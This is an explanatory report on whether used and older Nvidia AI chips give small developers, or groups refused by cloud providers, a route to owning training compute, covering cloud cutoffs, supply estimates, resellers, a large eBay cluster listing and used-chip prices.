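# Used and older AI chips as a way for smaller developers to own training compute

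## Cloud cutoffs and the case for owning older chips

Used and older AI chips are data-center processors that their first owners have retired, or that newer designs from the same maker have overtaken. Developers train AI models on these chips, called accelerators because they speed up the parallel arithmetic used in training. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A small developer usually rents accelerators from a cloud company, which can refuse or stop the service. Owning chips avoids that risk, and a small developer may be able to afford older ones, which are sold in bulk when large operators replace their fleets. Whether ownership is practical matters to small firms planning a budget, and to policymakers who may want a cloud company's refusal to stop a dangerous project and need to know whether the project could continue on second-hand hardware.

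### How developers rent compute, and how they lose it

Customers rent chips through an account with a provider, which owns the chips, the building and the network. The customer accepts the terms of service, reserves servers for some hours or months, and sends its data and programs over the internet. The largest providers are "hyperscalers" such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while smaller "neoclouds" specialize in renting out AI chips. For Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis models hourly rates in *NVIDIA B200* of about $1.73 per chip at hyperscalers, $2.07 at neoclouds and $2.60 at the retail tier. At the retail rate, a server with eight B200s costs about $500 a day, and the customer buys nothing up front.

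A fairly small number of companies provide these accounts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, which reflects the dominance of large American companies. Many of the systems serve remote users through clouds, so the research group Epoch AI estimates the compute that leading developers use separately from the compute they own, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

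A cloud cutoff occurs when a provider refuses, suspends or withdraws computing service to a customer. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, suspended the social network Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after the storming of the US Capitol. It had told Parler several times that users' posts broke its acceptable use policy (Goldman, *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*). Eleven days after the suspension, a federal judge declined to make Amazon restore the service (Cyprus Mail, *Parler loses bid to have service restored by Amazon*, 2021). In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after a review found preliminary evidence for press reports of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

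Neither customer was training a model. Parler lost its web hosting, and the Israeli unit lost storage and some AI services. But a provider would stop a training run in the same way, and the Microsoft case suggests what it would need to know first. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had never opened the customer's files. Its reviewers found evidence about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands by examining business records, including financial statements and internal messages. So a provider can act without seeing what a customer computes, but it may need a tip. Microsoft began its review because of an article in The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

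Both customers also looked for another provider. Parler struggled to find a host, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Judge rejects Parler's attempt to force AWS to restore services*. On the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. The extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that the Israeli unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted. It also cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. A customer cut off by one company may therefore lose some weeks and end up with a worse service. The cutoff becomes a serious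 barrier when other providers refuse the same customer, which is when owned hardware would matter most.

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud account for a provider to close. It decides what runs on the machines, and nobody reviews its usage records. If a landlord evicts the servers, the developer can in principle move them elsewhere. It still depends on other people for electricity, a building, spare parts and software, and it pays for the chips even when they are idle. A cutoff also need not end a rented training run, because developers save copies of a half-trained model as they go. A developer that keeps those copies outside the cloud can resume the run if it has access to other chips.

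### Units and chip generations

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and for modern accelerators usually in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed but increases rounding error.

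Published speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of two. For the H100, the chip that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024, NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, while SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989. The higher number is a "sparse" speed, which applies only when at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The lower, "dense" speed assumes no such pattern and is the right one for ordinary training.

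Even the dense speed is a theoretical maximum. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and they stand idle when something breaks. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, and with it the size of a run follows from a simple product:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds).

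To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this with dense 8-bit speeds, and for most chips the choice of number format makes little difference. But a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, equals about four H100s at 16 bits and almost nine at 8 bits, based on Nvidia's published dense speeds. By the 8-bit measure, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would be a very large purchase for a small firm, is less than 0.01% of that.

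| Chip | Generation | Release year | Memory | Peak 16-bit speed, dense (teraFLOP/s) | Maximum chip power | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 125 | 300 W | 0.13 |
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 312 | 400 W | 0.32 |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | 80 GB | 989 | 700 W | 1 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2024 | 180 GB | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 2.3 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 268 GB | 2,250 | 1,200 W | 2.3 |
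| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 4,000 | not listed | 4.0 |

The release years up to 2025 come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026). The V100's specifications come from NVIDIA (2019), the A100's from a later NVIDIA datasheet, and the B300's from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Del Sozzo and colleagues list a slightly lower power for the B300, 1,100 watts. The H200, another Hopper chip, uses the H100's processor with 141 GB of faster memory.

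Memory on Nvidia's data-center chips has improved more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. An older chip can therefore be much slower at arithmetic and still hold a useful share of a large model. For example, the larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed.

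A buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. Going by datasheet speeds, about eight V100s or a little over three A100s match one H100. But eight V100s draw up to 2,400 watts, while the H100 draws 700. The gap is wider in practice, because older chips also lose speed in ways that a datasheet does not show.

Older chips are not necessarily obsolete, however. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that recent generations have stayed in use for training frontier models, the most capable of their time, for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, more than three years after the H100's release. IFP expects that period of use to shrink because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. Second-hand buyers may therefore get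 good chips sooner, though those chips will also fall behind the newest ones sooner.

### Small buyers and refused buyers

Two different groups might want these chips. The first is small buyers, meaning firms, universities and nonprofits that are not frontier labs and can lawfully buy hardware. They want cheaper compute, or compute that nobody can withdraw in the middle of a project. They can still rent, or buy new chips if they have the money, so used hardware has to beat those options on cost and convenience, and a bad choice wastes their money.

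A refused buyer is a group that cloud providers will not serve because of who it is or what it plans to do. The provider intends the cutoff to stop the group's work. Such a group has no rental price to compare with the cost of owning chips, and it may accept old chips, high power bills and long delays that would make no sense for an ordinary firm. The main questions are whether it can assemble enough working compute, how long that takes, and whether anyone notices.

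A used cluster that costs twice as much as renting is a poor choice for a university, but the extra cost may not deter a well-funded group that cloud providers have refused. A seller that checks its customers' identity is a small nuisance to the university and possibly a real obstacle to the refused group. Small buyers presumably far outnumber refused groups, so any measure that makes used chips harder to get would mostly affect small buyers.

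### What counts as meaningful training capacity

Whether older chips give either kind of buyer "meaningful" capacity depends on the yardstick, and there are three in common use.

The most demanding goal is to match a current frontier run. In June 2025, the "Colossus" fleet of Elon Musk's xAI included 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, by IFP's count, along with 30,000 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilization, the H100s and H200s alone could perform an estimated 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, though xAI may have used much less on any single model. The target has also risen since then. The B300 now makes up most of the computing power that Nvidia sells, Rubin is in full production, and frontier companies buy the newest chips by the tens of thousands.

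Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With the same assumptions as before, about 3,250 H100s, less than a fiftieth of xAI's 2025 Hopper fleet, would reach the European threshold in 90 days, and about 32,500 would reach the Californian one. These fixed thresholds are convenient because anyone can calculate them, but they are only rough proxies for danger, since better training methods keep raising what a developer can get from a given amount of compute.

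The third yardstick is a particular capability, such as skill at finding software flaws or at answering questions in advanced biology. This is the hardest to express in FLOP, because a developer can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train it further on its own data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would then take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the European threshold. A single server with eight H100s could finish that in under two days at 40% utilization. Whether so little training would produce the capability depends on what the downloaded model can already do and on the quality of the new data. For many of the capabilities that worry policymakers, nobody has published a reliable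 estimate of the compute required.

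## Finding out how much used hardware is for sale

Nobody publishes a count of the used accelerators on the market. Nvidia gives rough totals of what it has sold, and resellers advertise what they have or hope to get, but companies retire chips without announcing it. Anyone who wants to know the supply has to start with the number of chips sold and subtract those that never reach the market:

used chips for sale in a year = chips sold × share still working × share leaving service that year × share of those sold to outsiders

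Sales are fairly well known, but the other three numbers are mostly guesswork. Even rough limits on them show whether a buyer might find hundreds of chips or tens of thousands.

### How many A100s and H100s Nvidia sold

The best evidence on sales is for the Hopper generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October of that year, excluding China. Epoch AI compared those totals with its own estimates of 4.3 million Hoppers and about 2.5 million Blackwells. It made these estimates by splitting Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing between chip types, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. The two Hopper counts differ by less than 10%, which hardly matters for judging the used market, but they are not fully independent because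 Epoch AI adjusted some of its prices after Huang's statement.

Nvidia has made no similar statement about the A100, so the total sold has to be estimated from revenue. Nvidia first shipped the chip in June 2020 and had nearly finished selling it by September 2023. In the fiscal year from February 2022 to January 2023, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing, and Epoch AI puts the average A100 price at $10,000 to $15,000. If all of that revenue had come from A100s, Nvidia would have sold between 750,000 and 1.1 million of them that year. The real number was lower, since the revenue also includes early H100s and a version of the A100 made for China. But this estimate leaves out A100s sold before February 2022 or after January 2023. One million is a reasonable round figure for the total, though it may well be too low.

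The supply of used chips depends as much on their age as on how many exist. Epoch AI assumes that a data-center GPU typically lasts between three and six years. Nearly all A100s are now in that age range, while most Hoppers are younger because Nvidia sold the bulk of them from 2023 to 2025.

### Chips that stay with their owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so these five companies decide what happens to most of it. The 71% includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the five probably own a somewhat smaller share of Nvidia's chips. Their share of A100s is unclear because Epoch AI's ownership data are weaker for the years before 2023.

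None of the five appears to have published how many accelerators it retires, moves to other work or sells. As a rough guide, most hyperscalers replace their core servers every three to five years, according to Linda Li of Li-Tong Group, the parent of the disposal firm Re-Teck, quoted in the trade publication Resource Recycling (Snowden, 2026). Her figure covers servers in general, and a company may keep the servers it replaces. For example, it can move A100s from training to lighter work, such as answering users' requests with a finished model, and use them for years.

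Rental companies also have a good reason to keep old chips, because customers still pay to rent them. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. When a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilization. Both companies benefit when investors believe that old chips hold their value, but the signed A100 contract is stronger evidence than a forecast.

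In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation, the yearly loss of value they record for their equipment, by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. He argued that five or six years is too long a life to assume for GPUs when Nvidia releases new ones every year. If he is right, large numbers of chips should leave service early. So far, the rental contracts support the companies' estimates. An owner will normally keep an old chip as long as its rent covers its power and space and no newer chip could use that space more profitably.

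Used chips should become plentiful when rental prices fall, which is also when a small firm gains least from owning chips instead of renting them. But a firm that no provider will rent to would benefit from the extra supply.

Loans also keep some chips off the market, because an owner that has pledged its chips to a lender usually needs the lender's consent to sell them, and the lender will want them earning rent. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025 that lets xAI's lenders take over its Colossus cluster after a default and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. CoreWeave alone has $18.8 billion of debt secured on GPUs. For a second xAI cluster, a separate company buys the chips and leases them to xAI for five years, so xAI has no chips there to sell.

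Some chips also fail. McNulty puts the failure rate of modern data-center GPUs at about 9% a year, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory. If every fault had destroyed a chip and the rate stayed the same, about 69% of a fleet would survive four years. The real share is probably higher, since a fault that stops a training run does not always ruin the chip. Owners may also scrap working equipment for security reasons, though they have less reason to scrap GPUs than disk drives, because a GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

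The table below applies the formula to these limits. Apart from the sales totals, the inputs are illustrative guesses, set far enough apart that the true values probably lie between them.

| | A100, low | A100, high | Hopper, low | Hopper, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1 million | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Still working | 70% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Leaving service in a year | 5% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
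| Sold to outsiders | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| For sale in a year | about 9,000 | about 200,000 | about 8,000 | about 285,000 |
| In H100-equivalents at 16 bits | about 2,800 | about 64,000 | about 8,000 | about 285,000 |

The results are too far apart to serve as a forecast. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many chips leave service each year, so evidence on that would improve the estimate most. Even the low figures would cover a small firm that wants a few hundred chips. A buyer that wants 10,000 at once could need more than a year's supply in the low case, and would compete with cloud companies for it. Some of the competition comes from China, where buyers were bidding up old A100 servers in June 2026 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*).

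### Where owners sell retired chips

Large owners often hand retired equipment to an IT asset disposition firm, which removes the machines, clears or destroys the disks, sells what still has value and returns part of the proceeds. An executive named Humm said in Data Center Frontier's *DCF Trends Summit*, a sponsored article, that speed matters because delay lowers the hardware's value. Disposal firms told Snowden that they expect the large wave of retired AI servers later this decade.

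In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Re-Teck's Li argues that operators should plan how AI hardware will be reused before they first install it, or they may be left with valuable machines sitting idle. Re-Teck makes money from this kind of work, so she has an interest in the advice. But if she is right, some retired accelerators are in storage, neither rented out nor listed for sale.

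Resellers, which buy equipment, test it and sell it from stock, are the most practical channel for a small buyer. Core 4 Solutions, a Minnesota company, offers a refurbished rack of 80 V100s with a network switch for $105,000 in *AI Computing 80x Nvidia V100 32GB SXM2 GPUs + 200GB Switch*. It says it has more than ten of these racks in stock, or over 800 chips. Each rack equals about 10 H100s at 16-bit peak speed. The company's *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* offers a single larger lot of 240 A100s in three liquid-cooled racks, with a fourth rack for cooling and network equipment. This lot equals about 76 H100s. Both products come with a one-year warranty under which the company sends a replacement before it receives the failed part. Other resellers publish less detail. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* advertises Nvidia's own eight-GPU servers in "limited stock",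 and buyers have to fill in a form.

Brokers' lists are a poor measure of supply because brokers arrange sales between other companies and may never hold the goods. Edgevana's *Live Inventory* (2026) showed 146,160 new GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, in May 2026. That is equal to nearly 5% of the Blackwells Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Edgevana had 30 of the 2,030 racks containing these chips ready to ship within a week of payment, and offered the other 2,000 for summer delivery. A seller can also offer the same machines through several brokers at once, so adding up brokers' lists could count one cluster several times.

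Newer exchanges try to bring these scattered offers together. Compute Exchange, which already helped customers reserve cloud GPUs, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished hardware on 17 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The company matches each buyer's request with a supplier it considers qualified, then helps with sourcing, shipping and the transaction. Requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but Compute Exchange has given no comparable figure for completed sales. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which sells price benchmarks for GPUs, so the company has a commercial interest in an active and visible market. Stoa, a rival exchange, makes the case for its own service in *The market behind AI hardware*, which argues that manufacturers, clouds, brokers,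 operators and resellers each show a buyer only part of the supply, and that traders still rely on private quotes and out-of-date lists.

Bankruptcies can put many chips up for sale at once, because creditors sell what the failed company owned. But the terms of xAI's loan suggest that the biggest clusters would stay in place. Lenders who can rent out a working data center have little reason to take it apart and sell the servers. A small buyer is more likely to benefit when a company with a few racks closes.

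Governments sell old machines at public auctions. *Pssst… Wanna Buy An Old Supercomputer?* (List, 2024) reported that the US government's auction site offered Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer in Wyoming, in 2024. Williams later reported in TechRadar Pro that it sold for about $500,000. Cheyenne ran on CPUs rather than GPUs, so it would have been little use for training a modern AI model. But the sale shows that a private buyer can legally acquire a whole supercomputer. A public auction also provides better evidence than a reseller's listing, because the previous owner and the winning bid are known.

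### The 9,600-GPU listing of October 2026

In October 2026, Core 4 listed a far larger machine on eBay. It was asking $59.7 million for 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), a Russian account, gives the fullest description of the hardware. Each rack had four compute nodes and three management nodes. A compute node held eight A100s with 40 GB of memory each, two 64-core AMD processors and 1 TB of ordinary memory. A management node had two processors and no GPUs. These figures are consistent, since 300 such racks would hold 9,600 GPUs and 4,200 processors, the processor total that Core 4 advertised.

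The cluster's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 3,000 H100s. If about one million A100s have been sold, the cluster would be about 1% of them. This one cluster is slightly larger than a year's supply in the table's low case, so if the offer was genuine, the low case probably underestimates supply for 2026.

It is harder to say whether the listing was a firm offer of equipment Core 4 already had. The company is a real reseller with a long record. In the forum post *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), an employee described a business in new and used servers, switches and disks, with much of its stock on eBay, and offered hard drives at $95 each. Hunt (2026), in *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster*, noted that the company had 99.9% positive feedback on eBay. But feedback earned largely on ordinary parts is weak evidence that a seller can deliver a $60 million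 order. Hunt pointed out that nobody had independently audited the specifications, and that a buyer would need to check serial numbers, GPU counts, memory, firmware and network equipment before paying.

None of the press accounts names the previous owner. The parts match Nvidia's first A100 servers, which suggests the cluster was built around 2020 or 2021. Few organizations ran that many A100s in one place at the time, so there are few possible owners. A buyer would want the name because the previous owner's records would show how heavily the chips had been used, how many had failed and whether a lender had a claim on them.

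There is no evidence of a sale either. CNews' *На маркетплейсе выставлен на продажу за $60 млн суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) reported that eleven people were watching the listing and one had put the cluster in a basket, but anyone with an eBay account can do that. PCWPlus.hu's *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* reported on 31 October that the listing had ended on 28 October, the day Tom's Hardware reported it, and that it was not known whether someone had bought the cluster or the offer had expired. Core 4 had also invited lower offers. The $59.7 million is therefore what the seller hoped to get. ServerNews's rough estimate for the GPUs, processors and memory was about $28.1 million, less than half the asking price.

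The episode still suggests that whole clusters of A100s are beginning to leave service, and that a reseller may offer one to the public. It does not show that a small buyer could use one, because the price did not include a building, power supply, cooling or staff. Core 4's racks of 80 V100s are much closer to what a small firm could install.

### Rack-scale systems and in-house chips

Future retirements may bring fewer chips that small buyers can use, even if the total number of retired chips grows. Most A100s and H100s sit in servers of eight, which an owner can remove from a rack and sell one server at a time. Epoch AI describes the NVL72 as the overwhelmingly popular form for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In an NVL72, 72 GPUs share one liquid-cooled rack and work almost as a single machine.

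A complete NVL72 rack with the GB200 version of the chip weighs 1.36 metric tons and draws 120 kW, according to the primer *Data Centers*. One rack of the eBay cluster had 32 A100s, which together draw at most about 13 kW, not counting processors and fans. Many older server rooms could not supply 120 kW to one rack or remove the heat, and perhaps could not bear the weight either. The rack is also hard to split up, because its trays of GPUs depend on its shared power, cooling and network switches. The primer forecasts that racks of the Rubin generation will draw between 250 and 900 kW.

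Smaller Blackwell servers exist, but some of them have similar limits. According to Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer AS -4126GS-NB3RT-LCC*, the server manufacturer sells one liquid-cooled model with eight B300s only as part of a complete rack with onsite service. A second owner would have to arrange cooling and service again. Removal is also harder. Data Center Frontier describes how disposal crews used to light, air-cooled servers now have to disconnect coolant pipes and move much heavier equipment.

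Buyers may be able to overcome these obstacles if they can pay enough. Core 4's cluster of 240 A100s is also liquid-cooled, and the company sells it with the cooling rack it needs. Resellers could do the same with Blackwell racks, and data centers that rent out space may install more liquid cooling by the time those racks are retired. If few buyers can house an NVL72, it might sell cheaply. A low price would mostly help buyers with money and a suitable building, which a well-funded refused buyer is more likely to have than a university department.

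In-house chips are a bigger loss to the used market. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) with the chip company Broadcom, uses many of them itself and rents others to cloud customers such as Anthropic. Amazon offers its Trainium chips through its cloud. Because these companies seldom sell the chips even when new, few outsiders have the servers, network equipment or experience to run them, and a retired TPU has no obvious buyer. The exchanges reflect this, as Compute Exchange opened with a focus on Nvidia's H100s and A100s, and all the models Stoa prices on its front page are also Nvidia's. As Google and Amazon spend more of their money on their own designs, a smaller share of the world's compute will become available second-hand.

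For the next few years, Hopper servers are the most promising source of used hardware. Nvidia sold about four times as many Hoppers as A100s, based on a rough estimate of A100 sales, and most were in eight-GPU servers that a buyer can house a few at a time. If first owners keep them for three to six years, most of those sold between 2023 and 2025 will leave their first owners between 2026 and 2031. Contracts like CoreWeave's suggest that many will leave toward the end of that period.

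## Reading the prices of used chips

In 2026 a buyer looking for a used A100 could find prices from $1,900 to $18,900. Much of this gap comes from differences in what each price covers. Sellers use the same name for chips with different amounts of memory, and some quote a bare part while others quote a tested one with a warranty. The rest is harder to explain because market prices rose through much of 2026, when many observers had expected old chips to lose value quickly.

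### What a quoted price covers

Most of the people who publish these prices also sell hardware or valuations. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives some of the highest figures. Barkr values loan collateral for lenders, who will lend more against GPUs if they believe the chips hold their value. For *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot collected resellers' listings in early 2026. He is the marketing director of Luxor Technology, which has its own interest in the hardware trade. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the hardware trader Standard Mobile Company, gives lower estimates, as does *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by Harrison, who works for a firm that resells companies' retired equipment.

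Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from used V100s, so they know what they paid, but their case for reusing old chips is stronger if the chips are cheap. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) compares forum posts, resellers' prices and estimates from Compute Exchange, a used-GPU marketplace. He could not retrieve eBay's completed sales, so his figures are mostly asking prices and estimates.

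| Chip | Price per GPU | What the price covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB | $60 | Bare part, bought in batches, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| V100 32 GB | $530–1,200 | Cards, mostly in small lots, March to August 2026 | Laurent |
| A100 40 GB | $1,900 | eBay listings, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 40 GB | $2,000–4,000 | A forum user's report of eBay prices, August 2026 | Laurent |
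| A100 40 GB | $7,800 | Refurbished, early 2026 | Philpot |
| A100, memory not stated | $2,800–4,500 | Trader's estimate, April 2026 | Standard Mobile Company |
| A100, memory not stated | $5,800 | GPU only, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, memory not stated | $10,000–15,000 | Valuation firm's range, April 2026 | Barkr |
| A100 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange's range, third quarter of 2026 | Laurent |
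| A100 80 GB | $18,900 | Listing for one PCIe card, early 2026 | Philpot |
| H100, version not stated | $15,000–20,000 | Equipment reseller's range | Harrison |
| H100, version not stated | $18,500 | GPU only, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| H100 PCIe | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange's range, third quarter of 2026 | Laurent |
| H100 SXM | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange's range, third quarter of 2026 | Laurent |
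| H100 80 GB | $25,000–30,000 | Valuation firm's range, April 2026 | Barkr |

Memory explains some of the largest price differences. A V100 with 32 GB costs roughly nine to twenty times as much as an equally fast one with 16 GB, partly because many current models are hard to fit into 16 GB and partly because the $60 price for the 16 GB card applies to batches. Barkr argues that resale prices follow memory more closely than speed, and that an H200 may fetch twice as much as an H100. The exchange Stoa displays a smaller premium, with the H200 at $33,850 and the H100 at $25,860.

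A chip's form factor also affects its price. A PCIe card plugs into a slot in an ordinary server, while an SXM module needs a matching baseboard. One forum user told sellers that 40 GB A100 modules go for as little as $2,500 because most people have no way to use them. Philpot found a baseboard with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or $1,800 per chip. Unlike A100 modules, H100 SXM modules cost more than the PCIe cards. They are faster, and their buyers are mostly companies that already run the right servers.

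A GPU bought alone also needs a server to run in. In the V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues priced at $22,000, the 128 GPUs accounted for only $7,680. Core 4's refurbished racks of 32 GB V100s cost about $1,300 per chip, including the servers, a switch and a warranty. Philpot puts a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000, or $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU, so a complete server can cost less per chip than some sellers ask for an H100 alone. He also reports that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. A small firm without technicians may spend less by paying that premium than by finding the bad chips itself.

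Nobody has measured how far below their asking prices used GPUs sell, but the rental market gives a hint. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If used hardware sold at the same 22% discount, an A100 listed at $9,500 would sell for about $7,400.

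With these corrections, most of the A100 prices make sense. A bare 40 GB module costs around $2,000 to $2,500, a 40 GB card somewhat more, and a refurbished one far more. An 80 GB chip costs $7,000 to $9,500. Cao and colleagues' $5,800 is probably for an 80 GB chip too, the version in their hardware comparison. Barkr's $10,000 to $15,000 is the hardest to accept, because it equals Epoch AI's estimate for new A100s and sellers were asking less for 80 GB chips a few months later. A buyer should treat it as a ceiling.

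### A curve fitted to past prices

A buyer who plans to resell the chips needs to know what they will be worth later. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to eBay listings for the 16 GB V100 and the 40 GB A100:

P(t) = P0 · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P(t) is the price t months after release, and P0 is the launch price. τ is the age in months at which the price has fallen to about 37% of P0. β describes how the rate of decline changes with age. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage of its value every month, and if β is above 1, that percentage grows as the chip ages.

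For the V100, released in May 2018 at $10,000, the fit gave τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43. For the A100, released in May 2020 at $12,000, it gave τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. The A100 was 70 months old in March 2026. Since (70/61.7)^4.66 is about 1.80 and exp(−1.80) is about 0.165, the curve gives a price of $12,000 × 0.165, or just under $2,000. At that age, the A100 loses about 12% of its remaining value per month under the curve.

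| Chip and date | Price on the curve | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB, May 2024 | $715 | $215, paid by the researchers |
| V100 16 GB, July 2024 | $600 | $170, paid by the researchers |
| V100 16 GB, March 2026 | $65 | $60 in batches |
| A100 40 GB, April 2025 | $5,300 | $4,500, asked for a PCIe card |
| A100 40 GB, March 2026 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| A100 40 GB, August 2026 | $1,000 | $2,000–4,000 |

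The curve matches the March 2026 prices, which the researchers used to fit it, but matches prices from other dates poorly. In 2024 the researchers bought V100s for less than a third of the price the curve gives for V100s of that age, possibly because they bought in bulk and the curve mostly reflects eBay listings. The curve also predicts that the A100 would lose half its value in the five months after March 2026, and there is no sign that it did. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reports figures from the price-index firm Silicon Data in which the A100 still held 25% of its original price in September 2026, when the curve gives 7%. The two figures may cover versions of the A100 with different amounts of memory, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

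The researchers report a nearly perfect fit, with R² values of 1.000 and 0.9997, but this is weaker evidence for their curve than it suggests. If they fitted the curve in dollars, the $10,000 and $12,000 launch prices would dominate the fit, and an error of a few hundred dollars on an old chip would barely lower R². They also had no used prices from the first three or four years after release. On their curve, an A100 loses less than 0.1% of its value in its first year, while Barkr estimates that GPUs typically lose 30 to 40% that year and then hold their price for two to four years.

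Neither pattern fits the B200, which MPAK reports was selling for 58% more than its launch price about a year later. An equation based only on age can't account for a shortage. The curve does show how little a low-memory chip may eventually be worth, since the 16 GB V100 lost 99.4% of its launch price in under eight years. But the curve is a poor way to predict what a particular chip will resell for.

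### The dispute over chip lifespans

Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once joked that when Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". But when critics later questioned how long Nvidia's chips stay valuable, a spokesperson answered that older ones find second uses in other data centers, where they can run finished models for users (inference) or do general scientific computing.

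In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argued that a resale market for older AI chips would need enough buyers to absorb them at good prices. He thought this market was far smaller than Nvidia's data-center sales of more than $115 billion a year, partly because most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own machines. New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for each group of buyers to take up the previous generation. He compared Nvidia with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30% of their value in a year.

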